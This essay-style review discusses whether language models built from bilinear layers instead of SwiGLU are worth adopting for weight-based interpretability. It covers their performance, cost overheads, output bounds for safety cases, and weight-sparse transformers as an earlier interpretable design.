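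Several groups are looking for activation functions that avoid these problems. *PowLU* (2026) proposes one intended to make language model pre-training more stable. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) replaces the Swish gate with one that closes for large positive inputs. Models with 9 million and 30 million parameters had nearly the same loss with either gate. If larger models behave the same way, SwiGLU's performance doesn't depend on growing without limit, and developers could restrict that growth with little effect on performance. A bilinear layer can't use a gate that closes, because such a gate is not a polynomial. It has to rely on normalization, weight decay or careful scaling instead.

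Models with layers that grow quadratically can be trained at scale. Nemotron-3, a family of language models from NVIDIA, uses the squared ReLU, which is z² for positive z and zero otherwise. Loshchilov and Ginsburg trained models with this architecture and up to 30 billion parameters, both with and without their own normalization. However, unlike a bilinear layer, the squared ReLU is zero for half of all possible inputs.

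The bilinear layer is also simpler in that rescaling its input changes the size of its output but not the kind of function it computes. Loshchilov and Ginsburg point out that the inputs to a SwiGLU gate must have a suitable scale, or the gate loses its nonlinearity. When z is small, Swish(z) is close to z/2, so the SwiGLU layer is nearly bilinear. At z = 0.1, for example, Swish(z) is 0.0525 and z/2 is 0.05.

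### What current models use

SwiGLU is still the most widely adopted gated layer in language models, according to *Prox* (2026), which gives Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. Gemma 3 uses an approximate GELU (*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, 2025). None of these models uses bilinear layers, and neither does Nemotron-3.

SwiGLU is popular more because it works in practice than because theory explains it. Shazeer offered no explanation for the success of gated layers and jokingly attributed it to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. The choice of gate function often seems to matter little. *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025) tried GELU, ReLU and Swish gates in small models whose layers use masks to save weights. All three matched or improved on ordinary SwiGLU,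 though ReLU did slightly worse than the other two.

Developers of large models still have reason to be cautious about removing the gate. Loshchilov and Ginsburg found that training loss differed by up to 1% between SwiGLU and the squared ReLU, and that SwiGLU was up to 5% slower. The tests of bilinear layers found differences of about the same size, but in much smaller models, so they can't show whether a bilinear layer would perform about as well as SwiGLU at 30 billion parameters.

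Riggs's models, with about 500 million parameters, appear to be the largest bilinear language models trained from scratch and compared with SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues trained their two smaller web-text models on about 32 billion tokens, but report no matching SwiGLU models. The TinyLlama model they converted is larger, at 1.1 billion parameters, but it had the gate for nearly all of its training.

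## Whether to adopt architectures designed for weight-based interpretability

The argument for building models from bilinear layers has three premises: that these layers perform nearly as well as standard ones, that their exact algebra makes mechanisms easier to find, and that findings from the weights support stronger assurances than tests on samples do. Each premise can fail separately. A bilinear model may perform well even though an auditor can't explain what it does, and a good explanation may still not support a guarantee.

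### What the extra cost amounts to

Pearce and colleagues say that bilinear MLPs can replace conventional ones in transformers at "minimal cost". In the language-model tests so far, bilinear layers needed at most about 8% more training than SwiGLU. The extra training time from replacing softmax attention as well is less certain. In a May 2026 post, *Black Boxes for Low-Stakes, Interpretable AI for High-Stakes*, Riggs put it at 15% in the worst case.

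The same percentage amounts to very different sums for different projects. Riggs spent about $500 on compute for all the experiments in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*. The table compares a project of that size with a frontier training run, assuming the run costs $1 billion.

| Computing needed | Extra cost for a $500 project | Extra cost for a $1 billion run |
|---|---|---|
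| 5% more | $25 | $50 million |
| 15% more | $75 | $150 million |
| 10 times as much | $4,500 | $9 billion |
| 100 times as much | $49,500 | $99 billion |

For a small specialised model, even the 15% overhead is trivial next to the cost of staff and data. Riggs notes that networks for medical imaging have only about 10–150 million parameters. For a frontier developer, the delay might matter as much as the money, since 15% adds almost two weeks to a 90-day run. The developer would also risk a larger overhead, because nobody has published a comparison with SwiGLU above about 500 million parameters. Riggs doubts that anyone would deploy such a model at the frontier if it were 50% worse.

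Bilinear attention might offset some of the penalty on long texts, where it needs less arithmetic. However, *Tensor Methods for Language Models* warns that theoretical savings often don't become measured speedups. Riggs also expects that training a bilinear model to be simpler to interpret would reduce its performance further. The 15% figure applies to a model that is easier to analyse, and nobody knows the equivalent figure for one that people fully understand.

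### Exact equations and explanations

In September 2026 Riggs reported that he could not yet interpret a tensor transformer (one with bilinear MLPs and bilinear attention) the size of GPT-2 small. He was trying to reverse engineer one language task and some toy algorithms, and found it very hard despite having exact equations, so he said he couldn't yet present such models as a safe alternative.

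One difficulty is that the same function can be written in many ways. For example, x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂² can also be written as (x₁ + x₂)², which is obviously simpler. For a deep network with billions of possible terms, researchers lack a general rule for choosing a form. Riggs says that tensor networks make it possible to calculate any quantity one can define, but that the field doesn't have good definitions of simplicity, features and circuits. He considers the missing definitions a bigger obstacle than performance.

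Exactness also doesn't prevent the number of terms from growing exponentially with depth. In a comment on his performance post, Riggs discusses 2022 work in which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, apparently split ordinary networks into terms of different orders. He expects the same approach to fail on tensor transformers because of this growth.

The size of a weight can be misleading too. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread examines "virtual weights", connection strengths calculated from a trained transformer's weight matrices. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size, and removing the least effective 70% barely increased the loss. Someone who read only the largest weights could miss important circuits and study connections that never matter on real text. The same mistake is possible with bilinear layers, because their features also overlap.

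Defenders of weight-based methods can reply that researchers may use data to choose which weights to examine and still describe those weights exactly. The covariance correction for eigenvectors works this way. This is reasonable, but the approach then loses some of the independence from data that made it attractive.

The exact algebra of bilinear layers has not yet produced a clear advantage over ordinary models on language, where the best bilinear example is still the hand-picked negation circuit. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* uses GPT-2 small, an ordinary model, as a test case because researchers had already worked out how it does the "greater-than" task, completing a range of years with a later year. That circuit relies heavily on MLPs, the part of the model that bilinear layers are supposed to make easier to read. The comparison is partly unfair because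 far more people have studied GPT-2. Riggs estimated in early 2026 that only four or five people worked on tensor networks full time.

### Bounds on outputs as a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Tests on sampled inputs can provide some of that evidence. If a model passes all of 10,000 random tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.03% of inputs drawn the same way. But we can infer little from this about inputs that an attacker chooses.

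A bound calculated from the weights could cover those inputs too. Suppose we explain a bilinear layer's output along one direction with a few eigenvectors, and every eigenvalue we leave out is at most 0.05 in magnitude. If RMSNorm comes before the layer and the input has 512 entries, the input's squared length is always 512. The part we left out can therefore never change the output by more than

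0.05 × 512 = 25.6

This bound holds for every input, but it is too loose to be very useful. An eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.6 contributes only about 0.6 when the input is spread evenly over all directions, so the possible error is more than 40 times as large as that contribution. The bound would fall to 0.6 only if every omitted eigenvalue were below about 0.0012. In a whole transformer, later layers could also amplify the error.

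Pearce and colleagues suggested such bounds but don't prove one for any of their models. Nobody appears to have published a useful bound of this kind for a trained bilinear language model. The closest results are a limit on truncation error in the weights by Dooms and colleagues, and a proof by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues that functions with a similarity of 1 are the same up to scale. The second result would help certify a simplified copy of a network, but only if someone had already shown the original was safe.

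Even a tight bound is useful only if it applies to something that matters. Whether a chatbot's answer helps a criminal depends on hundreds of tokens and what they mean, so a bound on one token's score is little help in predicting this. Bounds seem more promising for narrow systems whose output is the decision, such as a dose or a control signal.

### Earlier designs made for interpretability

Bilinear layers are one of several attempts to make networks easier to read by changing their architecture. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues introduced the softmax linear unit (SoLU), an activation function that multiplies a layer's neurons by their own softmax:

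SoLU(z) = z ⊙ softmax(z)

SoLU favours features that use a single neuron. The activations (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same length, shrinks to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). People could make sense of more neurons in SoLU models than in ordinary ones. However, the models needed an extra LayerNorm after the SoLU to perform well, and this can enlarge small activations again. Elhage and colleagues' analysis suggested that some features were still present but had become harder to find, spread thinly over many neurons.

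In other designs too, a network can have a larger share of readable parts without being more readable as a whole. A bilinear layer's complete tensor fully specifies its computation, but the layer's features can still be in superposition, and a summary based on a few eigenvectors can leave out many weak ones.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the model as they could while keeping it good at the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without forced zeros) with similar overall performance.

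One circuit, with nine connections, determines whether a string is closed with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records its type, and a later attention head copies the type to the end of the string. In another task, Gao and colleagues found that a model measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. Successful predictions about unusual inputs are strong evidence for an explanation, and there is no comparable evidence yet for bilinear language models.

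Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. They had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to work for frontier models. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Leo Gao's forum post about the paper, asked how the method could scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons.

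The small circuits may also be misleading. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. That circuit used about 30 nodes and was over 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "he" or "she". In another test, many pruned circuits followed a rule that failed on sentences the full model usually got right. Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising.

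*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines weights one at a time instead of relying on circuits for particular tasks. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that in tensor-based models, checking whether an explanation is faithful becomes a problem in algebra. Such a check could reveal that a simplified network reaches the right answers by a different method from the original model. It would be harder to apply to a circuit for a single task, because the circuit is supposed to differ from the full model on everything else. A similarity score over all inputs would therefore be low even if the circuit were faithful for that task.

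### Replacing MLPs in general-purpose models

Pearce and colleagues make the most ambitious case, presenting bilinear layers as a "drop-in replacement" in a wide range of settings. Some earlier interpretable designs made a network use concepts chosen by people, which required labelled data and reduced accuracy, whereas a bilinear model can learn its own concepts. They also argue that methods for ordinary MLPs, such as gradients and transcoders, depend on a dataset and may fail on unfamiliar inputs.

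Another argument for bilinear layers is that developers could adopt them before anyone knows how to interpret them fully. If better methods appeared later, auditors could apply those methods directly to models already in use. They would have to convert a SwiGLU model first or use an approximation.

A bilinear layer is a "drop-in replacement" for SwiGLU in engineering terms, since it has the same weight matrices. Calling it that overstates the gain in interpretability, because ordinary attention still contains a softmax, and the cost of replacing the softmax is less certain than the cost of replacing SwiGLU. A frontier developer would pay tens of millions of dollars for the possibility of better audits later.

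### Narrow systems where mistakes are expensive

Riggs considers black boxes acceptable where people can easily check the output, as with mathematical proofs that a computer verifies. For power grids, banks and medicine, he would use small interpretable models trained for one task. He argues that a completely interpretable model would have a large market even if it were ten times less efficient.

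Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explaining black boxes after the fact perpetuates bad practice and can cause serious harm, and that designers should build interpretable models from the start. But exact equations alone don't make a bilinear network interpretable. A doctor who can follow a short scoring rule can't follow a quadratic function with 131,328 coefficients.

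Others doubt that high-stakes systems need to be interpretable. In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), the biomedical researcher Nigam Shah says that AI models can be useful in medicine without being interpretable. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard describe a related worry among several authors that making medical AI more interpretable would probably make it less accurate. Patients would be harmed if a less accurate model missed more cancers. Riggs answers that understanding a model also makes it more reliable, for instance when a hospital uses a model trained on another hospital's scans. That is plausible, but he has no such model to test.

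He also expects that a working alternative would give regulators something to require. In the United States, voluntary accreditation for mammography began in 1987. Only half of the providers applied and half of those passed, and in 1992 Congress made accreditation compulsory. After seven people died from poisoned Tylenol capsules in 1982, regulators required tamper-evident packaging within two months. They could do this because manufacturers already knew how to make it. Both examples support his view that the technology has to come first, but the argument can't yet justify a rule because nobody can supply a fully interpretable medical model.

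### Test beds and transfer to SwiGLU models

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues think bilinear models are worth studying as "test beds" even if they never match standard ones, because they perform real tasks and still allow exact analysis. The value of this work then depends on how much of it applies to the SwiGLU models people use, such as DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.

There are good reasons to expect some transfer. In both kinds of layer, each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums, a and b, and uses the product to scale one column of P. The product can be positive or negative, so one column can represent two opposite features that never occur together. A ReLU unit can add its column but not subtract it. The table shows how closely the two products agree.

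| a (gate) | b | Bilinear | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 8.6 |
| 3 | −3 | −9 | −8.6 |
| −3 | 3 | −9 | −0.4 |
| −3 | −3 | 9 | 0.4 |

Opposed features could therefore appear in both models, but the conditions that activate them may differ. A bilinear unit can respond when both sums are positive or when both are negative, but a SwiGLU unit responds strongly only in the first of these cases, because it nearly switches off when the gate's sum is negative.

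Riggs adds that neither layer has a global limit on how fast its output can change with its input, because of the multiplication. He suggests that results from ordinary MLPs, such as the removal of normalization by fine-tuning, may therefore not carry over to gated models. If he is right, a bilinear model could be a better guide to a SwiGLU model than GPT-2 is.

Riggs expects bigger differences in attention. Bilinear attention is denser than softmax attention, so each position draws on more of the earlier tokens. A circuit in which one head copies information from a single token might be spread over many tokens in a bilinear model. Many large models also use a mixture of experts, which sends each token to only some of several MLPs. This routing isn't a polynomial either, but he thinks most of the benefits of tensor methods would remain.

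Researchers could test transfer with his four models with 500 million parameters, which pair each kind of MLP with each kind of attention. They could find a circuit in the fully bilinear model, look for it in the other three, and see which change makes it disappear.

### Methods for the models already in use

The alternative is to work on models that people already use. Gao and colleagues partly take this view, although they designed a new architecture. They think interpretable frontier models are infeasible with their method, so they also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the type of quotation mark recorded in the sparse model and translated the change back to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should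 end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They propose training a bridged sparse model for one important behaviour at a time, such as deception or refusal, and using the results in safety cases.

Bushnaq and colleagues' method for splitting weight matrices into simple pieces also works on existing models, as do Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoders. All three methods need training data and can produce a wrong account of the model, but using them doesn't reduce the model's performance.

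Riggs is very pessimistic about this strategy. He accepts that researchers can make progress without tensor networks, but doubts that they can do so fast enough. He gives tensor networks a 40% chance of solving interpretability completely, a personal estimate about his own line of research. His main argument is that tensor transformers are the easier case, so a method that fails on them is unlikely to succeed on a standard model. This is a good reason to try new ideas on bilinear models first, but it doesn't show that developers should deploy those models. It also means that his own difficulties with a model the size of GPT-2 small are discouraging for both strategies.
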